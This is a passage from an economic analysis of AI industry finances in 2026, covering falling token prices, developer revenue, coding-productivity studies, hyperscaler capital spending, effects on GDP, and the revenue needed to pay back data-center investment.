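AI developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, cites estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year. Text as good as GPT-3's cost $60 per million tokens in 2021 and $0.06 in 2024. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, report that the cheapest way to solve at least 60% of the problems in the Aider coding benchmark cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 eight months later.

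Customers who are satisfied with last year's AI capabilities can therefore get them for very little money, and revenue barely reflects this benefit. Most of Anthropic's customers buy better models instead. Azhar (2026) finds in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of the company's revenue comes from models no more than six months old.

OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can buy access to many companies' models. Nicolas reports that open models, which anyone can download and run, handled about 70% of paid tokens there in October 2026. Closed models, which can't be downloaded, still accounted for 72% of spending because they cost about six times as much per token. Some buyers evidently think the best models are worth the extra cost. The average price of closed models has nevertheless fallen, from $1.21 per million tokens in January to $0.52 in October.

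A price cut raises revenue only if use grows enough to make up for the lower price. OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model soon after releasing it in July 2026, and its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that use then rose tenfold. *'Not So Fast' in AI. OpenAI, Anthropic & the AI Economy* (Parekh, 2026) reports the increase but not the size of the cut, so the cuts below are hypothetical.

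| Price cut | New price, if the old one was $1 | Revenue after a tenfold rise in use |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.50 | 5 times as much |
| 80% | $0.20 | twice as much |
| 90% | $0.10 | unchanged |
| 95% | $0.05 | half as much |

OpenAI would have earned more from Luna unless it cut the price by more than 90%. Its total revenue might have risen less, since some customers probably switched to Luna from its more expensive models. Use of a new model tends to grow in its first weeks, so the price cut may not have caused the whole increase. Customers who came from Anthropic or a Chinese developer would add to OpenAI's revenue without increasing total use of AI.

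A developer can also make its product cheaper without changing the price per token. Friar said that OpenAI's Astra uses 68% fewer output tokens than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 for comparable results. Anthropic estimates that Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5. A customer who switched from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would therefore have to run about 67% more tasks to spend the same amount.

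So far, greater use has more than made up for lower prices at Anthropic. Its revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 despite the $600 million it gave up in price cuts, so use and other changes must have added about $6 billion. Demand may not always respond this strongly to lower prices, and if it doesn't, revenue could stagnate while the value to customers keeps growing.

### Spending that creates little new value

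Revenue can also exceed the net value a service creates. Suppose a developer spends $50 to serve a customer who pays $20 and gets $25 of benefit. The customer comes out $5 ahead and the developer books $20 of revenue, but the service used $50 of resources to produce $25 of benefit.

The subscriptions on which Anthropic may lose money bring in only 21% of its revenue. Cape Fear Advisors report that OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, or $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. Those costs include research on future models, so they don't show that OpenAI serves its users at a loss.

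Some of the money customers spend on AI comes from their investors. If a startup pays a developer $100 for models and sells the resulting service for $60, its investors supply the other $40. Monasterio (2026), in *After Anthropic, AI's low-calorie growth is over*, writes that some startups spend more on serving each customer than the customer pays. Monasterio, who runs an AI company that works in insurance, doesn't estimate the total amount of this subsidy. The total matters because Anthropic depends on a few large accounts, so one heavily subsidized customer could supply a noticeable share of its sales.

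Companies may also be spending from trial budgets, before they know whether AI is useful to them. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organizations have already pulled back because of the cost of usage. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) warned in June that a wider backlash over costs could hurt Anthropic especially, because it depends so heavily on business customers. The pullback hasn't been large enough to stop Anthropic's revenue from growing, and the retention figure suggests that many trials turned into regular use, but neither fact shows how much of today's spending is still experimental.

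AI can also take sales from older software. If a firm cancels a $50,000 subscription and has an AI agent build a replacement for $20,000, AI revenue rises by $20,000 while total software spending falls by $30,000. The firm has saved money, but the $20,000 went to replacing software it already had.

Malo and colleagues found mixed evidence that companies are replacing purchased software with software they build using AI. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, 32% said their organization had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. The survey didn't measure how much those purchases were worth. In the American national accounts, packaged software rose from 46.3% of software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms wrote for themselves fell slightly. Displacement was therefore still too small by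 2025 to reverse the national shift toward packaged software. The accounts measure in-house software by what firms pay their programmers, so they would miss any extra software that the same staff produced with AI.

### Programming as a test

Programming is the largest paid use of AI, and it leaves unusually good records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review and then added to the product. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

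The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of the increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached by April.

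That number is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two other statistical methods estimated the average effect of adoption at only about 14% and 18%, with weak statistical support. He and colleagues argue that these methods underestimate a benefit that grows with experience.

Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share that reversed earlier changes didn't rise. But He and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows what the added code was worth. They also consider the result an upper bound for the industry, since the company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending.

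Spending grew much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold, so the tool's cost per pull request rose from roughly $1.60 to $19.

The tool could still have been a good purchase. Suppose a developer costs the company $15,000 a month, a figure invented for this example. The $856 bill is less than 6% of that, so a 6% increase in the developer's useful output would cover it. If AI increases useful output by 46%, the added work is worth about $6,900, eight times the bill. This leaves out the considerable cost of checking the extra code, as the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled.

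In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the process through to finished software. They combined public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, with Microsoft's data on who used AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The estimated gains shrank at each step toward a finished product.

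| Measure | Output after adopting AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weights on the two, a choice made here for illustration, the relationship is:

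output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI's contribution and human effort both start at 1, tripling AI's contribution while human effort stays the same raises output by only 24%. Even an unlimited amount of AI-written code would raise output by no more than 26%.

They also looked at four marketplaces for apps, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose on most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* adds that downloads and reviews hadn't kept pace with the number of new apps. Some of the new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

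These results suggest that an extra dollar spent on coding tools has so far bought very little value in apps that the public uses. But businesses also write a great deal of software for themselves or for other businesses, which Demirer and colleagues didn't cover. That software may matter more for Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from businesses. The study's estimate for releases also includes no direct effect from the most autonomous agents, because they can't release software themselves.

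The limit on output also depends on people continuing to review code. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The rate of reversed changes stayed flat, but that measure can miss security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain. If AI review is good enough, companies could get more finished software for each dollar they spend on writing code. Otherwise, later repair costs will offset some of the apparent gain.

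## How much is being spent on data centers, and what does it do to GDP?

Capital expenditure at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (which owns Google) and Meta came to more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That was 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Most of the growth is for AI, but it has added little to American GDP because most of the equipment is imported.

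### What the four companies spend

Their combined capital expenditure has grown by more than 60% every year since 2023.

| Year | Combined capital expenditure ($ billion) | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 150 | – |
| 2024 | about 250 | about 65% |
| 2025 | about 410 | about 65% |
| 2026 | 720–740 (guidance) | 75–80% |

The 2023 and 2025 totals are sums of the companies' annual results. The 2024 total is derived from Fitzgerald's observation that the third quarter of 2026 alone equaled 84% of it. Guidance is what companies tell investors they expect to spend. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects a 2026 total above $800 billion when Oracle, another large cloud company, is included.

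| Company | Third quarter of 2026 ($ billion) | Growth in a year | Guidance for 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 118% | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 114% | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 30% | about 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 80% | 135–145 |

These figures match what the companies reported, except for Amazon's, because Fitzgerald includes finance leases, which are long rental contracts that accountants treat much like purchases. Amazon's own figure for the quarter was $75.9 billion, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese report on its call with investors. With that figure, the four companies' total is about $207 billion.

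The guidance is less certain than the quarterly results. To reach it, Alphabet would have to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, and Meta $49 billion to $59 billion, at least 40% more than in the third quarter. Microsoft has already cut its forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering data-center capacity.

Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald also quotes a forecast by one of the four companies that spending will "accelerate", but the companies have not yet given dollar figures. He thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely, which would be growth of less than 40%, the slowest since 2023.

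Nvidia's sales are a check on the spending that buyers report. Its latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, about double the figure a year earlier, and about 93% of it came from data centers, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is about $108 billion in data-center sales. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment makes up two-thirds of the cost of an AI data center, which would be $140 billion of the four companies' $210 billion. The comparison is loose, because Nvidia has many other customers and Alphabet and Amazon also design chips. Still, Nvidia's revenue would not have doubled if the buyers were merely relabeling ordinary spending as AI.

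### How much of it is for AI?

None of the four companies separates AI from the rest of its capital expenditure, so outsiders have to estimate the share.

Amazon's data center spending is the hardest to isolate because the company also builds warehouses. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion in the third quarter, or about 65%. (Fitzgerald gives 73%, which doesn't match his dollar figures.) *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) notes that the company's $220 billion plan for the year also covers robots and satellites. Still, Amazon (2026) attributes the increase in its spending over the past year primarily to AI.

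Alphabet puts the vast majority of its capital spending into computing infrastructure, with about 65% of that going to servers and networking and 35% to data centers. Microsoft has shifted further toward processors and other short-lived assets, whose share of its spending rose from half to about three-quarters over the year to the latest quarter, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese news report on its results.

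A processor in a cloud data center can run an AI model or an ordinary company database, and the two kinds of demand are hard to separate. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says that customers who spend more on AI also spend more on ordinary storage and computing.

The four companies spent $150 billion in total in 2023. As a crude estimate, if their spending on everything other than AI were still $150 billion, AI would account for $570 billion to $590 billion of the 2026 guidance, or about four-fifths. Any AI equipment they were already buying in 2023 would make the true share higher, and any growth in ordinary cloud computing since then would make it lower.

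Some of the growth also reflects higher prices. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that demand from data centers has pushed up the price of memory chips and other inputs. The amount of equipment has therefore grown more slowly than the spending on it.

### Where the money comes from

Until recently, the cloud companies could pay for their data centers with cash from their existing businesses. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that in 2026 the capital expenditure of the five largest, including Oracle, will exceed the cash from their operations for the first time.

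The change is clearest in the four companies' combined free cash flow, which fell from $209.1 billion in the twelve months to September 2025 to $62.4 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. The total for the twelve months to June 2026 was $150.6 billion, so most of the fall came in the last quarter, and another quarterly drop that large would make free cash flow negative.

Free cash flow can fall even when a company's operations are bringing in more cash. Amazon's operating cash flow rose 29% over the year to $168.3 billion, but its purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion, so its free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Microsoft was the only one of the four companies with positive free cash flow in the third quarter.

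Alphabet's free cash flow for the quarter was minus $9.1 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). The company sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares, together more than four times the shortfall, and bought back no shares. Besides capital expenditure, the shortfall was caused by a $5.2 billion European fine and a $3.2 billion increase in inventory, apparently in part to supply customers who buy Alphabet's AI chips as complete systems. Without the fine and the added inventory, free cash flow would have been close to zero.

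Companies can also rent data centers that others build. Meta owns 20% of two projects, in Louisiana and Texas, that are expected to cost $41 billion in total. It has agreed to invest about $8.2 billion, leaving other investors to provide $32.8 billion, and it will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029. Most of the construction cost therefore never appears in Meta's capital expenditure, although the buildings are for Meta's use. So the four companies' total is an imperfect measure of AI spending, because it includes warehouses and leaves out much of what they plan to rent.

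Some of the outside money is private credit, which means loans from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market. In his March draft of the same paper, Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley projection that outside investors will provide more than half of the $2.9 trillion that cloud companies need for extra computing from 2025 to 2028, including about $800 billion in private credit. Lenders are willing to provide it because the tenants have high credit ratings and sign long leases. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating, so when they rent computers from a cloud company, they also rely on its ability to borrow.

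This makes the risk harder to see, because a cloud company may have little debt compared with its size while lenders have financed 70% to 80% of the cost of a building it rents. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) describe the same shift from cash flow to debt in *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks.

### Why a commitment isn't spending

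At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to buy $924.4 billion of goods and services, according to the company's quarterly filing, cited in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). That is more than four times its planned capital expenditure for 2026. The contracts cover chips, servers and electricity, but also video rights, and Alphabet's obligations extend past 2031.

To see how a commitment differs from spending, suppose a cloud company signs a contract in December 2026 to buy $10 billion of chips in each of the next five years. Its commitments rise by $50 billion at once, but its capital expenditure for 2026 doesn't change. When the first chips arrive in 2027, that year's capital expenditure rises by $10 billion and the remaining commitment falls to $40 billion. Adding the $50 billion to the company's spending plans for the next five years would count the same chips twice.

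Some commitments never become capital expenditure. Electricity is an operating cost, and chips that Alphabet resells as part of complete systems go into inventory. Alphabet also has $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment, which it has to honor only if those companies fail to pay.

A purchase contract is nevertheless firmer than a spending forecast. A company can lower its forecast at the next results announcement, as Microsoft did, but it usually has to pay or negotiate to get out of a contract. Contracts therefore make later spending harder to interpret. If Alphabet is still buying large numbers of chips in 2028, it may be because of contracts it signed in 2026, based on what its executives believed then.

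### How a data center enters GDP

GDP measures what a country produces. Statisticians calculate it from spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose an American company spends $100 on a data center, including $75 on equipment from abroad.

1. The whole $100 counts as investment, which adds $100 to GDP.
2. The $75 of foreign equipment counts as imports, which takes $75 away.
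3. The remaining $25 is American production, such as the work of builders and electricians.

The subtraction only removes the $75 already counted in investment, because another country produced that equipment. It doesn't mean that imports harm the economy.

The example uses the import share that the Harvard economist Jason Furman assumes. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) puts the share close to 90% for computers and 80% for communications equipment, but only about 10% for construction. Furman counts spending on all three above its 2015 to 2022 trend, which had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. A quarter of that is about 0.3%, which is also his estimate of how much the data centers have raised GDP.

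Furman supplemented this multiplication with the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy, which has 284 equations and allows for indirect effects. For example, construction workers spend their wages, which adds to GDP. But because the economy was already close to full employment, the central bank in the model raises interest rates, which holds back housing and other investment.

Rising share prices roughly double the effect on GDP, because people spend more when their shares are worth more. Seven companies involved in the AI buildout account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch. Furman estimates that the data centers and the stock market together have raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

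He warns that this is only one model, and that the import share could be higher than 75%, which would make the effect smaller. The estimate also excludes any productivity gains from using AI. He thinks such gains may have begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

### Why other estimates are much higher

A year earlier, Furman himself had calculated a much larger effect. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025), a Fortune article, reports his calculation that the American economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of 2025 without investment in data centers and information technology. According to the same article, this investment was 4% of GDP but accounted for 92% of GDP growth.

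The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The 2025 calculation covered all information-processing equipment and software, and it didn't subtract imports. If three-quarters of the extra investment had come from abroad, the 92% would fall to 23%. That is probably too low, since American companies produce much of their own software, but the figure still depends heavily on imports. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) similarly find that AI-related investment gave demand an outsized boost in the first three quarters of 2025, but contributed less to GDP growth once they accounted for imports.

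The 2025 calculation also removed the technology investment and left everything else unchanged. Furman pointed out at the time that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower without the AI boom, so other industries would have grown more. He guessed that this extra growth might have made up about half of the loss.

Other investment appears to have suffered. Private investment excluding data centers, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power, adjusted for costs, fell 13% over the past year. Higher interest rates may explain some of these declines. Factory construction fell most, by 22%, and that could also have causes unrelated to AI.

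The 92% and 0.3% figures also differ partly because they measure different things. The 92% is a share of GDP growth over six months when growth was slow. The 0.3% is a difference in the level of GDP that built up over more than two years, so it comes to less than 0.15 percentage points of growth a year.

### Compared with railroads and telecoms

Furman puts the buildout at about 2.5% of American GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year, and says it has already passed the telecom boom of the late 1990s. The 2.5% includes ordinary business computers as well as AI equipment, so the 1.3% above trend is a better measure of the boom itself. But Epoch AI, which uses a similar method, notes that companies may be cutting back on other computers to pay for AI, in which case spending above trend would understate the AI share.

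The four companies also build in other countries, so dividing their total spending by American GDP would overstate how large their American spending is relative to the economy. Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of their spending is in the United States.

Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft has figures for earlier booms, but they are averages over many years and the peaks were higher.

| Investment | Share of American GDP | What the figure is |
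|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1865–1890 | 2.4% | Yearly average |
| Electrification, 1905–1925 | 1.1% | Yearly average |
| Interstate highways, 1956–1973 | 1.6% | Yearly average |
| Telecoms and fiber, 1996–2003 | 0.8% | Yearly average |
| Data centers and their equipment, 2026 | 2.5% | Current level, including ordinary computers |
| Data centers and their equipment, 2026 | 1.3% | Current level above trend |

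American telecom companies invested about $120 billion in 2000, their peak year, or about 1.2% of GDP. AI spending has passed that peak even on the narrower measure, though only slightly. It probably hasn't passed the railroad peak, which must have been higher than the railroads' average of 2.4%, because AI spending reaches 2.5% only when ordinary computers are included.

Measured from the start of each boom, AI investment has come close to the railroad and telecom peaks in less time. A chart from the investment company Vanguard shows AI investment up about 1.1 percentage points after three to four years. Railroads peaked at about 1.3 points and telecoms at about 1.2, both after five years or more. The late 1990s boom looks bigger if the comparison includes all information technology investment, which rose from 3% of GDP to nearly 5% between 1995 and 2000, according to Liaquat Ahamed in Fortune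 (2026).

The claim that AI will far exceed every earlier boom depends on projections. Van Nieuwerburgh's September draft puts average investment from 2025 to 2032 at about 3.6% of GDP, assuming companies complete 183 gigawatts of American data centers by 2032. His March draft had 2.8%, and a later version has 3.2%. Greenstein (2026), in *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast*, objects that these figures give the cost of a certain amount of building without allowing for how prices, bottlenecks and politics would affect construction. He considers half of the 3.2% plausible, or 1.6% of GDP, which is the same share as the interstate highways and well below that of the railroads.

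### What the spending is evidence of

Building a data center adds to GDP whether or not anybody uses it afterward. Furman's 0.3% and Nvidia's revenue for the quarter would be the same even if the new data centers turned out to be useless. If AI is useful, that should eventually show up in productivity, where Carollo and colleagues find only small effects so far. They attribute most of the recent rise in American productivity growth to causes that predate generative AI.

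The builders' expectations are still some evidence, because executives have information that outsiders lack. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, says demand still exceeds supply (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Jassy says customers take up Amazon's AI chips almost as fast as the company installs them. If they are right, the new equipment is being used, which counts against the most pessimistic version of the boom reading. But some of those customers are AI developers spending their investors' money, so full data centers don't prove that end users will pay enough to cover the cost.

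Shareholders seem less sure about the spending than executives do. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after it reported its third-quarter results, and Amazon's fell about 7% in after-hours trading, though disappointing sales contributed to both drops. Executives may also keep building because they fear losing customers to a rival more than having too many chips. If so, they would place much the same orders for a year or two whether they expected AI to transform the economy or only thought it might.

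## How much revenue would the spending need to pay for itself?

By the best-known rule of thumb, customers would have to pay about $1.7 trillion for AI services to justify one year of data-center building at the late-2026 rate. They can spread those payments over the equipment's working life, though, and estimates of the chips' lifespan range from about two to eight years.

### Cahn's calculation

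In June 2024, David Cahn, an investor at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, estimated in *AI's $600B Question* that AI would need to bring in $600 billion a year to pay for the spending on data centers. He started with Nvidia's yearly sales and doubled them twice. The first doubling covers the rest of the data center, since chips are about half of the cost and things like buildings, energy and backup generators are the other half. The second covers the gross margin of the businesses that use the computing to sell AI services. If they need a margin of 50%, their customers must pay twice what the computing costs.

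Cahn put the revenue needed at $200 billion in September 2023 and at $840 billion by June 2025. *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) raised the figure to $1.5 trillion in July. Nvidia has since reported data-center sales of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October, which brings the figure to about $1.7 trillion. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

| Step | June 2024 | November 2026 |
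|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's sales at a yearly rate | 150 | 430 |
| Doubled for the rest of the data center | 300 | 861 |
| Doubled again for the sellers' margin | 600 | 1,722 |

Strictly, Cahn uses Nvidia's forecast for its fourth quarter. Nvidia expects total revenue of about $130 billion in that quarter, which has an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If data centers again bring in 93% of revenue, the spending would need $1.9 trillion in revenue to pay for itself, or $1.8 trillion without the extra week.

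Both doublings are rough. Chips make up 60% of the cost of a new data center, up from 40% about five years ago, according to Exponential View figures summarized by The Business Engineer. Using 60% lowers the $1.7 trillion to about $1.4 trillion. Cahn instead expects his method to give too low a number, because expensive memory adds to the cost of everything around the chips and because Nvidia's sales don't include the chips Google designs for itself. As a check, he doubles the roughly $750 billion that forecasters expected hyperscalers to spend on data centers in 2026, which again gives $1.5 trillion.

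That check still assumes sellers will want to earn a 50% margin. If competition pushed the margin down to 30%, customers would have to pay about $1.2 trillion to cover the same $861 billion of data centers. The spending would pay for itself sooner, but the companies would have less left for research, salaries and shareholders.

### A lifetime's revenue or a year's?

The main objection is that people often compare the figure with what the industry earns in a single year. Cahn's latest version states explicitly that the figure is the revenue one year's equipment must earn over its lifetime. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* describes the $600 billion as annual revenue, and nothinglinear's *The AI Bubble?* does the same with $3 trillion, which is Cahn's total for everything built since ChatGPT's launch. Cahn's own 2024 essay encouraged this mistake, because it subtracted what technology companies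 might earn from AI in a year and called the rest a "$500B hole".

Over six years, $1.72 trillion comes to $287 billion a year. That is less than the AI industry's annualized revenue in October, which Exponential View estimates at $345 billion. But if companies keep building at the same rate, each year's equipment will need to bring in another $1.72 trillion. After six years, six sets of equipment would be in use, each needing to bring in $287 billion a year, for a total of $1.72 trillion a year. Comparing $1.72 trillion with a single year's revenue is therefore premature, but it shows roughly how much revenue the industry would need in the early 2030s if building continues at today's pace.

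Paying for what companies have already built would take much less revenue. If they stopped building now and revenue grew about 12% a year from October's pace, it would add up to Cahn's $3 trillion within six years. If the equipment has only three years of use left, revenue would have to grow about 85% a year.

Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, use a standard valuation model, in which money counts for less the later it arrives. They estimate that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX have spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion from it. The six would need $2.4 trillion in AI revenue over the next six years to break even, or $3.8 trillion to match the returns on their existing businesses. Bernstein and Cummings consider this implausible, but their figures imply AI revenue of about $180 billion this year. Growth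 of about 24% a year from there would produce $2.4 trillion, and 38% would produce $3.8 trillion. Revenue that arrived late would have to be somewhat larger, but neither rate is extraordinary for a market that has just quadrupled in a year. The six companies' plans to keep building are a greater obstacle to breaking even.

### Working from depreciation

Depreciation is a yearly expense, so it can fairly be compared with yearly revenue. Suppose capital expenditure is $730 billion, the middle of the four largest companies' guidance for 2026, with 65% going to servers and the rest to buildings that last 20 years. The 65% is the share of capital expenditure that Alphabet spends on servers and networking. Alphabet depreciates that equipment over six years and its data centers over seven to 40, according to Fitzgerald.

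The example adds an invented figure of $35 billion a year for electricity, staff and repairs. It also adds a 10% return on the money invested, the rate Dubach uses.

| Yearly cost ($ billion) | Servers last six years | Servers last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Servers ($475 billion) | 79 | 158 |
| Buildings ($255 billion) | 13 | 13 |
| **Depreciation** | **92** | **171** |
| Running costs | 35 | 35 |
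| Return on capital, first year | 73 | 73 |
| **Total, first year** | **200** | **279** |

Because the return shrinks as the equipment loses value, the revenue needed averages about twice the depreciation over a server's six-year life. Exponential View also uses a ratio of about two, putting AI depreciation in 2026 at about $111 billion and the revenue needed to support it at $223 billion. Data center owners have to receive that much, and AI developers and app makers must cover their own costs on top of it.

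The yearly cost of one year's building is manageable, but each new year of building adds another yearly cost before the earlier ones end. The next table shows the four companies' AI spending, estimated as in the previous section by subtracting $150 billion a year from their total spending. The 2027 figure is based on Fitzgerald's guess of $1 trillion in total spending, and AI spending is assumed to grow 25% a year after that. For simplicity, the table includes a full year's depreciation in the year of purchase. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

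| Year | AI spending | Depreciation, six-year servers | Depreciation, three-year servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 13 | 23 |
| 2025 | 260 | 45 | 84 |
| 2026 | 580 | 118 | 220 |
| 2027 | 850 | 225 | 397 |
| 2028 | 1,060 | 359 | 590 |
| 2029 | 1,330 | 526 | 775 |
| 2030 | 1,660 | 724 | 980 |

From 2026 to 2028, spending less than doubles, while depreciation on servers with a six-year life triples. Even if AI spending stayed at $850 billion from 2027 on, depreciation would rise to about $535 billion by 2030. A company's costs therefore keep rising for several years after it stops increasing its budget.

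The assumed path adds up to about $5.5 trillion from 2026 to 2030, close to the $5.7 trillion that Bernstein and Cummings expect from their six companies, so it is not extreme.

### How long do the chips last?

In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, accused the hyperscalers of lengthening their depreciation schedules to make their profits look higher. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, which could inflate earnings by as much as 27% at Oracle and 21% at Meta, according to *AI isn’t a bubble—but it’s showing warning signs* (Nolan, 2025). The companies use schedules of five to six years, while Burry thinks a top chip's economic life is nearer two or three, according to Price of Thinking. Azhar notes that Burry had also bet against Nvidia's shares, so he stood to gain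 if others agreed with him.

If he is right about lifetimes, his $176 billion estimate now looks too low. In the table above, shortening the assumed lifetime from six years to three adds about $500 billion of depreciation over the same three years. The difference is probably due in part to companies raising their spending plans since he wrote.

A depreciation schedule affects only when a chip's cost appears in the accounts, because the company paid for the chip when it bought it. The number of years the chip can earn money matters more.

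The argument for a short life is that better chips keep arriving. Cahn's example in 2024 was Nvidia's B100, which was expected to deliver 2.5 times the performance of the H100 for 25% more. That is twice the performance per dollar, so ignoring electricity, an H100 would have to rent for about half its earlier price to compete.

The Business Engineer reports that the price of a one-year H100 rental contract fell 44%, from $3.05 an hour at launch to $1.70 in mid-2025. By mid-2026 it had risen to $2.40 because demand for running AI models had surged. Azhar says that six-year-old A100s are still in service, and Exponential View finds that the T4, an eight-year-old model, earns a gross rental yield of 42%.

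This is good evidence against a fixed life of two or three years. It is weaker evidence for a life of six or eight, because it comes from a shortage, when customers will rent whatever they can get. Rents could fall again as quickly as they did before mid-2025. The T4's yield is also easy to overrate, because it leaves out the cost of electricity and Exponential View may be measuring it against the chip's current price. If so, a T4 now worth $500 (a hypothetical price) would bring in only $210 a year. Where electricity or space is scarce, an owner may do better by replacing a chip that still works.

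Whether today's data centers look profitable depends on how long their chips are assumed to last. By Exponential View's figures, AI revenue first exceeded depreciation in the last quarter of 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, cloud companies and neoclouds had 19% of their AI revenue left after depreciation if chips last six years, and 36% if they last eight. Extending the same calculation to a three-year life gives depreciation of as much as $1.49 for every dollar of revenue. These figures don't include the costs of electricity or staff.

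### Ratios from 28 down to 2

Azhar tracks the boom with a ratio of AI investment to AI revenue, which he calls industry strain. It fell from 6.1 in autumn 2025 to 4.7 about five months later. Azhar treats 3 as the level at which revenue firmly supports investment, and he expected the ratio to reach it by the second quarter of 2026. The equivalent ratio for telecoms peaked at just over 4 before the industry crashed.

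The 4.7 ratio dates from early 2026, but Exponential View's later estimates allow a rough update. It expects cloud companies' capital expenditure to reach $848 billion in 2026, of which $535 billion is above the trend from before the AI boom. Industry revenue for the twelve months to October was $188 billion. Dividing spending by revenue gives 4.5 for all of the spending and 2.8 for only the part above trend, so whether Azhar's forecast came true depends on which spending figure he would use.

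A change of method can also change the ratio. Nolan reports that Azhar's gauge turned red in November 2025 partly because Azhar had switched from forecasts of revenue and investment to figures for the previous twelve months.

Other writers get very different answers for the same boom. The highest comes from alphatalon, in *The Emperor's New Compute*.

| Source | Spending | Revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
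| alphatalon | At least $730 billion a year, all capital expenditure | $25–30 billion, hyperscalers only | 28 |
| Dubach's strict revenue total | $690 billion, hyperscalers in 2026 | $63–73 billion that companies confirm | about 10 |
| nothinglinear | $725 billion, four companies in 2026 | $50–100 billion, largest AI firms | 9–10 |
| Dubach, *AI Capex Arms Race* | About $300 billion, AI only, 2025 | $40–60 billion, 2025 | about 7 |
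| Bernstein and Cummings | $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 | $277 billion since 2024 | 4.3* |
| Exponential View's estimates | $535 billion above trend, 2026 | $188 billion, past twelve months | 2.8* |
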